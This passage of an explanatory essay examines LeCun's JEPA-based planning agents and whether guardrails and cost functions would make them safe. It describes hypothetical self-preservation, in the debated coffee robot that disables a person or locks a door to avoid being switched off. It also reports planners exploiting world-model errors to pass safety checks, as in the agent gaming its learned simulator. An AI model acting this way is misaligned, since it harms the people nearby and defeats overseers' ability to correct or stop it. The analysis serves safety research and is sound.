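Engineers write IC, the intrinsic cost, and training can't change it. LeCun wants it fixed in this way to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low, something presses too hard on an arm, or a fire is near. LeCun suggests that it could fall when people nearby are happy, though deciding what belongs in it is hard. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that it would penalize breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour.

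TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A memory module stores past states with the time and intrinsic cost of each. The critic takes an old state from memory and learns to predict the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. If the robot's battery has often gone flat an hour after the robot passed the charger without stopping, the critic will learn to assign a high cost to passing the charger, even though nothing is wrong at that moment. LeCun notes that some reinforcement learning methods train a critic in a similar way.

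The actor proposes actions and improves them. The last module, the configurator, prepares all the others for a task, for example by setting perception to detect cups, and divides long tasks into subgoals. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it could learn to choose subgoals. The configurator also sets the weight of each term in the intrinsic cost and can turn a term off by setting its weight to zero, so the intrinsic cost is not entirely fixed. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to these weights could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including those meant to keep it safe.

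### One decision, step by step

The agent makes a decision in six steps:

1. Perception encodes the sensor readings as the present state, s(1).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of T actions, a(1) to a(T).
3. The world model, f, predicts the state after each action: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the sum, and the agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no better plan.
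6. The agent carries out the first action, looks at the world again and starts over.

In other words, the agent searches for the actions a(1), …, a(T) that

minimize C(s(2)) + C(s(3)) + … + C(s(T+1)), where s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

A guardrail is a safety condition that a plan must satisfy before the agent may carry it out. Engineers express it as a formula g that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative in all others. The agent's problem then becomes:

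minimize C(s(2)) + C(s(3)) + … + C(s(T+1)), subject to g(s(t)) ≤ 0 for every t from 2 to T+1.

The agent can do step 5 in two main ways. If small changes in an action produce small changes in cost, the agent can calculate which direction of change lowers the sum and adjust every action a little in that direction. If the cost jumps, or the agent has only a few distinct actions to choose from, it has to try many candidates. LeCun admits that either search may be very difficult in practice.

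*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) explains that this procedure lets an agent take on a new task without retraining, because only the cost function has to change. By comparison, a robot trained by imitation can only copy what it has seen, and one trained by reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error in the physical world. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2023) would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic after a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

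Planning is slow, and the agent has just one world model, so it can plan only one task at a time. LeCun therefore also gives it a faster mode. Once the agent has found good actions by planning, it trains a separate network to produce them directly, much as a learner driver eventually changes gear without thinking. In this mode the agent chooses actions without using the world model or the cost function, so the guardrails have no effect unless engineers add a separate check.

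### The coffee robot

Suppose the coffee is 4 metres straight ahead and a person is standing in the way. The path around the person is 7 metres long. The robot moves one metre per step, and each step adds 1 to the cost until the robot has the coffee. The table compares four versions of the cost function.

| What the robot minimizes | Cost of going through the person | Cost of going around | Path it takes |
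|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 4 | 7 | Through |
| Steps, plus a penalty of 2 for hitting someone | 6 | 7 | Through |
| Steps, plus a penalty of 5 for hitting someone | 9 | 7 | Around |
| Steps, on condition that it stays half a metre from people | Forbidden | 7 | Around |

With the bare cost function, the robot drives into the person because the formula has no term for people. For the condition in the last row, engineers could write g(s) = 0.5 − d(s), where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. On the straight path, d falls to 0, so g rises to 0.5 and the agent must reject the plan. If the other path stays at least 1 metre from everyone, g is at most −0.5 and the plan is allowed.

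The middle rows contain a penalty, which is weaker than a condition. Any penalty above 3 protects the person here, but if the way around were 12 metres long, a robot with a penalty of 5 would again go straight through, for a total of 9 instead of 12. A condition works however long the detour is. If every path breaks it, the robot has no permitted plan, so engineers must also give it something safe to do, such as waiting. It is unclear which kind LeCun means, because his 2023 slides define guardrails as "immutable objective terms", which are penalties, but also describe them as implementing constraints. Both kinds depend on accurate predictions, and whether they would hold is a separate question. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) combines a JEPA planner with a rules program outside the learned model, which can refuse an action.

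The critic matters when the robot can't plan far enough ahead to reach the coffee. If it looks only five steps ahead and has to avoid the person, going around and standing still both have a cost of 5, because neither gets the coffee within five steps. The critic estimates the cost after that. Going around would leave 2 metres to travel, for a total of 7, while standing still would leave all 7 metres, for a total of 12.

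The robot repeats the whole procedure after every action, so it can correct its plan. Suppose its first step takes it a metre sideways and the person then walks away. Six metres of the detour remain, but the coffee is about 4.1 metres away in a straight line, so the robot drops the detour and goes straight there.

### How JEPA learns to predict

None of this works without a good f. LeCun wants to learn it with JEPA, which trains two neural networks together. An encoder, E, turns each picture into a summary, and this summary serves as the state s. A predictor, f, takes the summary and an action and predicts the summary of the next picture. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, give the basic training formula:

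loss = ‖f(s(t), a(t)) − s(t+1)‖²

Training adjusts both networks over many recorded examples to reduce the squared distance between the predicted summary and the encoder's summary of what actually came next.

The encoder can reduce the loss by leaving out the unpredictable detail that held back LeCun's earlier work on video prediction. LeCun and Manyika describe a similar shortcut in engineering, where a network can sometimes predict the lift and drag on a body without simulating the airflow in detail.

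A summary is often much shorter than the picture. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an encoder often reduces them to about 1,024. But V-JEPA 2, which Meta built in 2025, turns a picture of 196,608 numbers into a longer summary of 360,448. A summary helps, whatever its length, because its features are chosen to be easier to predict than pixels.

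A world model can't always predict the things that matter. When a car approaches a fork in the road, for example, the model may be unable to tell which way the driver will turn. LeCun adds an input, z, for what the model can't know. If z is 0, the model predicts a left turn, and if z is 1, it predicts a right turn. The agent can then plan for the average case or the worst one. But with two possibilities at each step, there are more than a million possible futures after 20 steps.

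An encoder that is allowed to leave things out can reduce the loss to zero by leaving everything out. If E gives a summary of all zeros for every picture, and f always predicts zeros, every prediction is perfect. Researchers call this collapse. A collapsed world model would be useless to the coffee robot, because every plan would lead to the same predicted state and the planner couldn't use the predictions to choose between plans.

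Researchers prevent collapse by adding requirements to the training. VICReg, a method LeCun favours, requires each number in the summary to vary by at least a set amount across a batch of examples. It also penalises redundancy among the numbers. Liu and colleagues add a third network that has to use two successive summaries to work out which action the robot took. It can't do this if all the summaries are the same.

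A summary can pass such tests and still be bad for planning. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that don't collapse but omit physical information the planner needs, which it calls "physical representation laziness". The coffee robot's summary might record the whole room but not how full the cup is. Extra training on physical measurements reduced the problem. Such a fault may also be hard to spot. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that JEPA produces no readable picture of its predictions, although some researchers train a separate network to draw one.

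### The V-JEPA 2 experiments

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gave LeCun's design its first major test on real robots. The team trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict summaries of the hidden parts. Video alone can't teach a robot what its own movements will do, so the team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts.

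To set a task, the researchers showed the system a picture of the result they wanted. The cost function was just the distance between the summary of this picture and the summary the model predicted would follow from a movement. For each movement, the planner tried 800 random candidates, then another 800 close to the best of those, and so on for ten rounds. Evaluating these 8,000 candidates took 16 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes to evaluate 800. A full pick-and-place task had 18 movements, so V-JEPA 2 needed about five minutes of computing and Cosmos would have needed over an hour.

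The team tested robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared the planner with Octo, a system trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
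| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the researchers helped the planner a lot with pick-and-place. They gave it two extra pictures, one of the hand gripping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of movements. People therefore chose the subgoals, a task that LeCun's design assigns to the configurator. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, each plan covered only one movement. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

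### Planning further ahead

In April 2026, researchers from Meta and several universities tested the V-JEPA 2 planner without the extra pictures. Given only a picture of the final result, it failed in all 100 attempts to move a cup or a box (*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, 2026). To move a cup, the hand must first reach and grasp it, which can make the scene look less like the final picture. A planner that always chooses actions that make the scene look more like that picture won't take this first step.

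Adding a second world model that predicts further ahead at each step solved much of the problem. Each of its actions stands for a series of small movements. This slower model plans a route to the final picture, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the faster model. With both models, the arm succeeded with the cup 70% of the time and with the box 60%, and its success with drawers rose from 30% to 70%. A rival system, π0.5-DROID, which turns camera pictures and typed instructions directly into movements, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box after training on far more data. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

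The second model helped more on longer tasks. In a simulated test of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the ordinary planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17% when the goal was 75 steps away instead of 25. With two models, it fell only from 89% to 61%.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own kind of summary. LeCun and several others on the team work at AMI Labs. The team tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where three levels raised its success rate from 18% to 73%, but a fourth lowered it to 63%. The higher levels retained the robot's position but lost information about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. In another simulation, they lost information about a second object that sometimes jumped to a random place. People are also hard to predict, so a guardrail that protects them might work only at the lower levels,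 where that detail remains.

The results were weaker for handling objects. The higher levels discarded little in those tasks, and in the block-pushing test a third level made planning worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on recordings from real robots but have not yet used it to control one.

The distance to a goal picture is also a crude cost function. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a score for how likely each candidate is, which the world model computes in a single pass. Using this score, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal picture, compared with 60 using the distance. With typed instructions it completed 94. But the method no longer predicts the states along the way, which LeCun's guardrails are supposed to check.

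### How far this is from human ability

A ten-year-old can clear ten things from a dinner table. A robot that moves each one successfully 70% of the time will clear them all without a mistake about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). It could try again after some failures, but not after breaking a glass.

LeCun used a similar calculation to argue against language models in his 2023 slides. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, only 37% of 100-token answers would be right. His calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. World models have a related problem. Assran and colleagues found that errors build up because each prediction starts from the last one. A robot can limit the damage by looking at the world again after each action. Limiting it is harder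 when the plan covers months and the first sign of a mistake may come too late.

The number of possible plans also grows with their length. If a robot chooses among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. Planning at several levels reduces this number, but so far researchers have tested it on tasks such as moving a cup or crossing a maze. Liu and colleagues report success rates between 85% and 100% on four simulated tasks where the goals were only 25 steps away.

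The experiments also leave out much of the 2022 design. The planners in *V-JEPA 2* and *H-JEPA* have a perception module, a world model and an actor, but they choose actions only to match a goal. They have no intrinsic cost, no critic that learns from memory and no configurator that chooses tasks. LeCun wrote in 2022 that making the whole system work would probably take many years.

The system receives its goals as pictures, which would limit even a perfect planner. A photograph can show a robot where to put a cup, but it can't specify a goal like running a hospital well. Assran and colleagues list this reliance on pictures among the system's limitations and suggest using language instead, as Hu and colleagues have begun to do.

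## Whether guardrails would make such an agent safe

LeCun's confidence that engineers can make AI safe rests largely on guardrails. He thinks a language model can't have real ones. Developers train it on examples of good and bad answers, which makes bad answers rarer but doesn't rule any out. By contrast, engineers could build a planning agent to reject every plan that would break a condition they set.

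LeCun told the 2025 summit that a language model gets its objective from the prompt, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. He called this "a very weak specification", because what the model does with a prompt depends entirely on its training. An agent of his own design, he said, "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". In a Paris talk quoted by Language Log, he said such systems would be controllable and safe by design, "not by fine-tuning". On the podcast *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* in May 2026, he went further and argued that language models are intrinsically unsafe.

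In LeCun's 2023 slides, an agent that plans at several levels has guardrails at each level. He would also build chatbots this way, with a system that plans the meaning of its answer under conditions on truth and toxicity and a language model that only puts that meaning into words. He writes that minimizing the cost functions for these conditions "gives guarantees" and that training on human feedback would be unnecessary.

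The claim has merit. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, a million requests will produce about 100 harmful answers. A condition that works prevents every harmful answer. Users also can't get the agent to ignore the condition with a clever prompt, because the condition isn't part of the prompt.

LeCun compares guardrails to laws. In the 2019 episode *Yann LeCun* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a machine with an objective and no constraints will do damaging things to achieve it. He said people would too, which is why societies use laws and education to shape their "cost function". In a 2023 slide on how to solve the alignment problem, he wrote that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities", and that this is called law making.

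But laws work partly for reasons that don't apply to a formula. Most people don't want to commit murder anyway, judges can apply a vague law to a case nobody foresaw, and the police are stronger than nearly any offender. When someone finds a loophole, parliament can close it, provided the damage wasn't permanent. The same slide recommends "trial and error" in sandboxes. This is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with safety by construction, because if engineers have to discover by trial which guardrails work, the architecture alone doesn't guarantee safety.

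In his latest statements, made in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that recent incidents with AI agents mainly exposed defects in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界. But engineers at a leading AI company designed the sandboxes he blames for those incidents, and engineers at such companies would also design the guardrails.

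### What a guardrail needs in order to work

The agent checks its conditions against predicted states, because the real ones haven't happened yet. What LeCun's design guarantees is therefore that no plan the agent carries out breaks a condition according to its own world model. Four more things must be true before that protects anyone:

1. The condition captures the harm.
2. The agent's summary of the world contains the information the condition needs.
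3. The world model predicts the harm.
4. The search for good plans doesn't seek out the world model's errors.

If the coffee robot must stay at least half a metre from people, it could obey this rule perfectly and still leave a boiling drink where a toddler can reach it. Engineers could add conditions about hot drinks and toddlers, wet floors, and blocked fire exits, but each would cover only a harm that somebody had thought of. Preventing a catastrophe would require a condition such as "people stay in control", and nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

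Even a good condition needs the right input. The formula for keeping half a metre away uses d, the distance to the nearest person, but a JEPA summary is a long list of numbers learned in training, none of them labelled d. Engineers would have to train another network to estimate d using the summary. If its estimates can be wrong by 20 centimetres, a robot that seems to be 50 centimetres away may be only 30 away. Raising the limit to 70 centimetres would allow for that error. But no limit helps if the encoder has dropped the information. A condition against spilling coffee is useless if the summary omits how full the cup is.

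The world model must also predict the harm, which it can't do if the harm occurs after the period the plan covers. If a robot plans five steps ahead and leaves a cup on the edge of a shelf, the cup may fall an hour later. The model will also have the fewest examples of the worst harms, because serious accidents are rare and nobody will let robots injure people to collect data.

Uncertainty makes guardrails harder to specify. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from people, and a person in the corridor is equally likely to step into its path, leaving a distance of 0, or away from it, leaving 2 metres. The average distance is 1 metre, so a plan to drive on satisfies the condition on average but hits the person half the time. Planning for the worst case protects the person, but somebody could always do something unexpected, so a robot that prepares for every possibility may never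 set off.

### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

An error that is harmless in a forecast can be dangerous in a planner. A weather forecaster who is wrong once in 200 days is excellent, but a planner doesn't encounter its model's errors at random. It compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, and a plan can look best because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans, all of them unsafe, and the world model wrongly passes 0.5% of unsafe plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of plans and error rates. The last row uses 8,000 plans because the V-JEPA 2 planner tried that many candidates for each movement.

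| Unsafe plans considered | Model wrongly passes 0.5% | Model wrongly passes 0.01% | Model wrongly passes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | almost 100% | 55% | 0.8% |

In practice, the model tends to misjudge similar plans in similar ways, so it may wrongly approve a hundred of them or none. This makes a failure less likely in any one decision than if the errors were independent, but once the planner has found a plan that the model wrongly approves, it can make the same mistake every day. The V-JEPA 2 planner also searches near its best candidates so far, so a single plan that wrongly looks good leads it to try hundreds of similar ones.

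It is also unrealistic to assume that every plan is unsafe. When safe plans exist, the agent chooses an unsafe one only if it passes the guardrail and scores better than the safe ones. It will often score better, because a guardrail matters only when the agent would otherwise prefer a forbidden plan. If the coffee robot's model wrongly predicts that the person in the way will move aside, the straight path passes the check, and the robot takes it because it is shorter.

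*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an early case of the problem. They trained an agent to play a video game inside a simulator that a neural network had learned from recordings of the game. The player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. The same movements did not stop the monsters from firing in the real game.

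Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator more random to stop the agent from relying on its quirks. With very little randomness, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. The agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player who moves at random. With more randomness, it averaged 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. Increasing the randomness further lowered the real score.

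LeCun has worked on this problem with Mikael Henaff and Alfredo Canziani (2019). They trained a driving program inside a learned model of dense traffic and penalized it for entering situations where the model's predictions were uncertain. They measured this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the predictions. A similar method trains several world models and treats any plan on which they disagree as unreliable. If five models each wrongly passed 0.5% of unsafe plans, independently of one another, all five would pass the same unsafe plan about three times in a trillion. But models trained on the same recordings make some of the same errors. If a tenth of the errors are common to all five, they will all pass the same unsafe plan at least 0.05% of the time, and 1,000 unsafe plans would again give a 39% chance of a failure.

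These methods help with errors that the models can detect. In 2023, LeCun listed "planning with inaccurate world models" and preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space among the open problems.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) shows why further experience may not correct an agent's bad model of the world. In the paper's theory, an agent can represent only a limited set of world models, none of them quite true. It adopts whichever fits its experience best, then takes the action that is best according to that model. Because its actions determine what it experiences next, the agent can settle into a loop in which a bad action produces data that support the false belief behind it.

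For example, a warehouse robot might learn that people always get out of its way, because the staff have learned to jump aside. Each time it drives at them and they jump, its belief grows stronger, until the robot meets a visitor who doesn't see it coming. A larger penalty for collisions wouldn't help, because the agent multiplies the penalty by the probability it assigns to a collision, which is close to zero. Xu and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion, that safety may depend more on which beliefs an agent can hold than on the size of its rewards. Their experiments studied faults such as flattery and deception in six families of language models, so nobody has yet shown that the loop occurs in a robot with a JEPA model.

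### A test of guardrails that predict

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether prediction makes agents safer. Both the agents and the world models that predict the effects of their actions are language models, so the study tests the idea of a predictive guardrail rather than LeCun's version of it.

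The researchers gave four language models office work on a computer, such as publishing a report without revealing anyone's personal details, and simulated housework, such as cleaning a fan, which the agent should switch off first. Each agent worked under three arrangements. In the first, it had no predictions. In the second, it could ask a world model for advice but was free to ignore it. In the third, the world model checked the agent's actions and could veto them. After a veto, the agent had to propose another action, which was also checked. The third arrangement is the closest to LeCun's guardrail. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

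For office work, the safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent breaks rules about tools, files and information. For housework, the table gives the share of all attempts in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Office safety: no predictions | Advice | Veto | Safe housework: no predictions | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23% | 24% | 22% |
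| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28% | 29% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 28% | 22% | 26% |

The veto made all four agents safer at office work, which supports LeCun's preference for binding conditions over advice. But GLM's score for completing office tasks fell from 86 to 77 and GPT's from 90 to 85, and the agents processed on average more than six times as much text per office task. In housework, the veto clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM did worse with it.

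Small differences in the table mean little. GPT never asked for advice during housework, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 percentage points lower when advice was available. The predictions can't have caused the drop, so chance or the mere presence of an extra tool can move these figures by several points.

Advice failed for a different reason in the office. Agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of tasks and nearly always changed their planned action afterwards. But at most 20% of the recorded corrections, and none of GPT's, turned an unsafe action into a safe one. One agent took a forecast of zero risk as permission to publish and made no further checks.

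Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately. They showed seven language models the beginning of each recording of a finished task and asked whether a particular later action would break a rule. The models looked up to six actions ahead in office work and three in housework. Many were right most of the time but missed a large share of the dangerous actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 in 100 are dangerous, a model that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several models also became much worse at spotting danger after the first action, although the decline wasn't steady and one, Qwen-AgentWorld, held up fairly well. In housework, many models missed more dangerous actions when they had only general safety advice or rules drawn from other examples instead of the exact rules for the task.

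In the last set of tests, the researchers tampered with the predictions given to Qwen. Replacing the explanation of a risk with irrelevant text raised the office safety score by about 3 points and lowered task completion by 10. The researchers conclude that the agent wasn't really using the content of the predictions. That is partly right, but the test kept the original verdict of safe or unsafe, so the veto could still stop dangerous actions without the explanation.

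Reversing the verdicts too, so that the world model blocked safe actions and allowed dangerous ones, raised the safety score to 90, the highest of all, but cut task completion to 14. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so judging a guardrail by its safety score alone could lead someone to choose a broken one.

The researchers also replaced the predictions with observed results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the computer environment. This amounts to a world model that makes no errors about the next step. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 it achieved with ordinary predictions. The checks covered one action at a time, and a series of actions that each pass can still cause harm.

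LeCun's design would avoid some of this. His planner is a calculation that rejects any plan predicted to reach a forbidden state, so it can't misread a prediction or treat it as reassurance. It also checks whole plans instead of single actions, but this requires good predictions many steps ahead. The language models did badly at these, and errors also build up in JEPA planners. The agents in the study revised a proposal when the veto stopped it, whereas his planner would try thousands of candidate plans. This gives it far more opportunities to find one that the model wrongly predicts is safe.

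### Proving that a plan is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose replacing such checks with mathematical proof. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead show only that the probability of a violation stays below some limit. LeCun's agent has versions of the world model and the specification, but it tests plans one by one and has no verifier.

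A simple example shows what the verifier adds. Suppose the coffee robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second and needs half a second to notice someone and stop, and people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. In that half second, the robot travels at most 0.5 metres and a person at most 0.75 metres. So if the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 1.25 metres, it will have stopped by the time they could touch. Under these assumptions, this holds for every plan the robot could consider, so a planner won't find an exception however many plans it searches.

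Then a child runs down the corridor at 3 metres per second. In half a second the child covers 1.5 metres, and the robot may still be moving when they collide. The proof is valid, but it assumes that people walk. Engineers could allow for running children by having the robot brake at 2 metres, but in a busy office it would then be stopped for much of the day. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect the child and that the brakes work.

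If the proof limits the chance of harm to e when the assumptions are true, and the assumptions are false with probability d, the real chance of harm is at most e + d. Suppose a proof reduces e to one in a million, but the engineers can be only 99% sure of their assumptions. The real chance of harm is then at most about 1%. Lowering that limit much further would take better knowledge of the world, because a better proof could reduce it by at most one in a million.

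Work since 2024 has mostly developed parts of the approach. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on it designed by Dalrymple. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns records of an agent's past behaviour into a simple map of states, with a probability for each move between them. A standard method from software verification then calculates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, and the system intervenes if the probability is too high. The calculation is exact for the map, but the map covers only the kinds of behaviour in the records. Engineers can at least inspect a separate rules program, such as the one in *GURU*.

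Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that makes predictions but has no goals. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that, in the short term, such a predictor could improve the guardrails that companies already use to monitor agents they don't trust. A predictor without goals would have no motive to approve a dangerous plan. But it could still make mistakes, and an agent that searched thousands of plans could find a dangerous one that the predictor wrongly rated as safe.

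A 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues may help verifiers check agents that have no separate world model. The proof, described in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026), shows that an agent must contain a good model of how its environment changes if it performs well enough on a sufficiently rich range of tasks with many steps. It applies to agents that can see everything relevant and always act the same way in the same situation. Verifiers might be able to extract and examine such a model. But the model would include any mistakes in how the agent expects the world to behave, so verifiers would still need an independent description of the world to compare it with.

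How useful a proof is therefore depends on where the agent works. In a chemical plant, one of the uses AMI Labs has in mind, engineers know the relevant physics, can measure temperatures and pressures, and can limit the agent to controlling a few valves. They can list their assumptions and test most of them. An agent that writes software, hires people and negotiates with companies affects the world in far more ways. Its world model would have to cover how people respond to arguments they have never heard and how other programs react to code that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has a list of assumptions for such a model, so the size of d is unknown.

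## Whether anyone can write the cost function

Guardrails rule out some plans, and the cost function determines which of the remaining plans an agent carries out. An agent with a badly chosen cost function may therefore carry out harmful plans that the guardrails allow. LeCun thinks designers can choose a good cost function because a machine has only the drives they give it.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured the ones that did. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. In their view, AI did not evolve, so it needs no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set. They point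 to female Asian elephants, which are intelligent but cooperate without clear hierarchies, and to male orangutans, which sometimes fight over females. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) is similarly sceptical of films in which machines acquire a humanlike drive to survive.

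The argument works against the fear that a clever machine will want power for its own sake, but it doesn't show that a machine will never seek power for another reason. Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, points out as turntrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that evolution's ability to produce a survival instinct doesn't mean that nothing else can.

LeCun would also build in good drives. In a 2022 paper, he suggested an intrinsic cost that makes human company and praise rewarding to the agent and human pain unpleasant. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI nurturing instincts towards people, and LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants AI to have empathy and be subservient to humans. He would add many simpler rules,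 such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. An engineer can measure the arm's speed and its distance from people, and identify what the hand is holding. Nobody has a comparable formula for empathy, and a rule of subservience must specify whom the machine obeys when people disagree.

### The coffee robot and the off switch

Instrumental convergence means that very different goals tend to make the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. When LeCun posted his article on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used this idea to argue against it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

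Russell described a decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, because the robot can't fetch the coffee once it is off. This is true even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a love of power.

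Suppose the robot's cost function assigns 100 to failing to bring the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the person alone then has an expected cost of 1. The alternatives below take a little effort, and the last column adds a penalty of 50 for harming anyone.

| Plan | Expected cost, no safeguard | Expected cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
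| Carry on and risk a switch-off | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the person | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| Lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The penalty makes the robot lock the door instead of disabling the person. Engineers could penalize locking doors too, but the robot might then hide the switch or talk the person into going home. In Russell's problem, pressing the button carries no penalty, so any risk justifies it. But with the figures in the table, the robot would leave everyone alone if the chance of being switched off were below 0.1%.

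LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on, so people can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. He argued that if the safeguards failed, a second machine designed only to neutralize the first would win, given similar computing power. He also thinks subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others.

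The point about delivered coffee is right for a single errand, but the ultimate goal of the agent in LeCun's 2022 paper is to minimize its intrinsic cost "over the long run", and its battery will need charging again tomorrow. The comparison with orangutans doesn't help much with a planner either, because a planner adds up costs. The robot in the table locks the door to avoid an expected cost of 1, even though staying on is only a subgoal.

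Zador objected that attacking people is rarely a robot's best plan because they may fight back. That threat protects people better from weak robots than from strong ones. Zador also objected that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is another thing he wants to avoid.

They also argued about Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, since capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun called it unremarkable, because companies correct bad side effects when they appear. The example supports both of them, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective partly because the system couldn't plan against them, which a capable world-model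 agent might be able to do.

LeCun conceded that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update them. Zador conceded that value alignment is unsolved. Russell's proof covers only the problem he defined, and he aimed his wider warning at systems that optimize a fixed, known objective. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that has a bad objective nobody can change and enough power to threaten humanity.

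In his paper three years later, LeCun required that the intrinsic cost not be changeable by learning or by "external modifications". This would stop an agent from rewriting its own drives. But it would also stop its engineers from making the corrections he had called necessary, unless they kept some way to change the cost.

Turner thinks both sides were confused and should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given their beliefs about the agent's possible objectives. For example, suppose switching an agent off leads to one outcome, leaving it on can lead to any of nine others, and someone assigns costs to the ten at random. The lowest-cost outcome will require the agent to stay on nine times out of ten. With 99 other outcomes, that rises to 99 times out of 100. As LeCun points out, designers don't choose costs at random, but they have to choose more carefully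 the more an agent could do if it stayed on.

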